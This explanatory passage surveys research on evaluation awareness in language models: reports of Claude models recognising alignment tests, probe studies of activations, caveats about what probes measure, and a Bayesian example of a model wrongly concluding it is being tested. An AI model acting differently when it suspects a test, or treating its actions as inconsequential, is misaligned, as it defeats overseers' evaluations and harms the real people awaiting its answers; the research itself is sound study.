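Some models have said that they suspected they were being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Opus did so without prompting in 2024, while searching for information its testers had asked it to find. The paper also reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests and often identify their exact purpose.

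Other researchers look at the activations instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used simple probes on six models, with both test prompts and prompts from real use. In all six, the probe at the best-performing layer rated the test prompt as more test-like in over 70% of random pairs containing one prompt of each kind, where guessing would give 50%. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compared 15 models from four families, with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion weights, and found that the signal grows steadily with size.

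These figures may show less than they seem to. Tests often have a distinctive style, with tidy wording and a clear right answer, and a probe can detect a network's representation of that style even if the network hasn't concluded that it is being tested. Researchers also found information in the trained Othello network before anyone had shown that the network used it. To show that a model represents being tested and acts on that representation, researchers would have to change the internal signal while keeping the prompt the same, and see the behaviour change as a result.

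A model may represent tests without ever mentioning them, and a model that says "this looks like a test" may be repeating a phrase from its training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* argues that developers' own reports confuse representing tests with mentioning them, and measure both in different ways. A shared benchmark such as *EvalDetectBench* (2026), designed for the most advanced models, could at least make the results comparable.

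A model can also notice a real clue and still place itself wrongly. Suppose that a certain stilted wording occurs in 60% of tests and in 1% of real requests. If one conversation in a hundred is a test, the probability that a conversation with this wording is a test is

0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0099) ≈ 0.38.

A model trained mostly on exercises might instead start by assuming that half of all conversations are tests. The same wording would then raise its estimate of the probability that it is being tested to 0.98. It would be almost certain that its actions had no real consequences, even though the odds are better than three to two that a real person is waiting for the answer.
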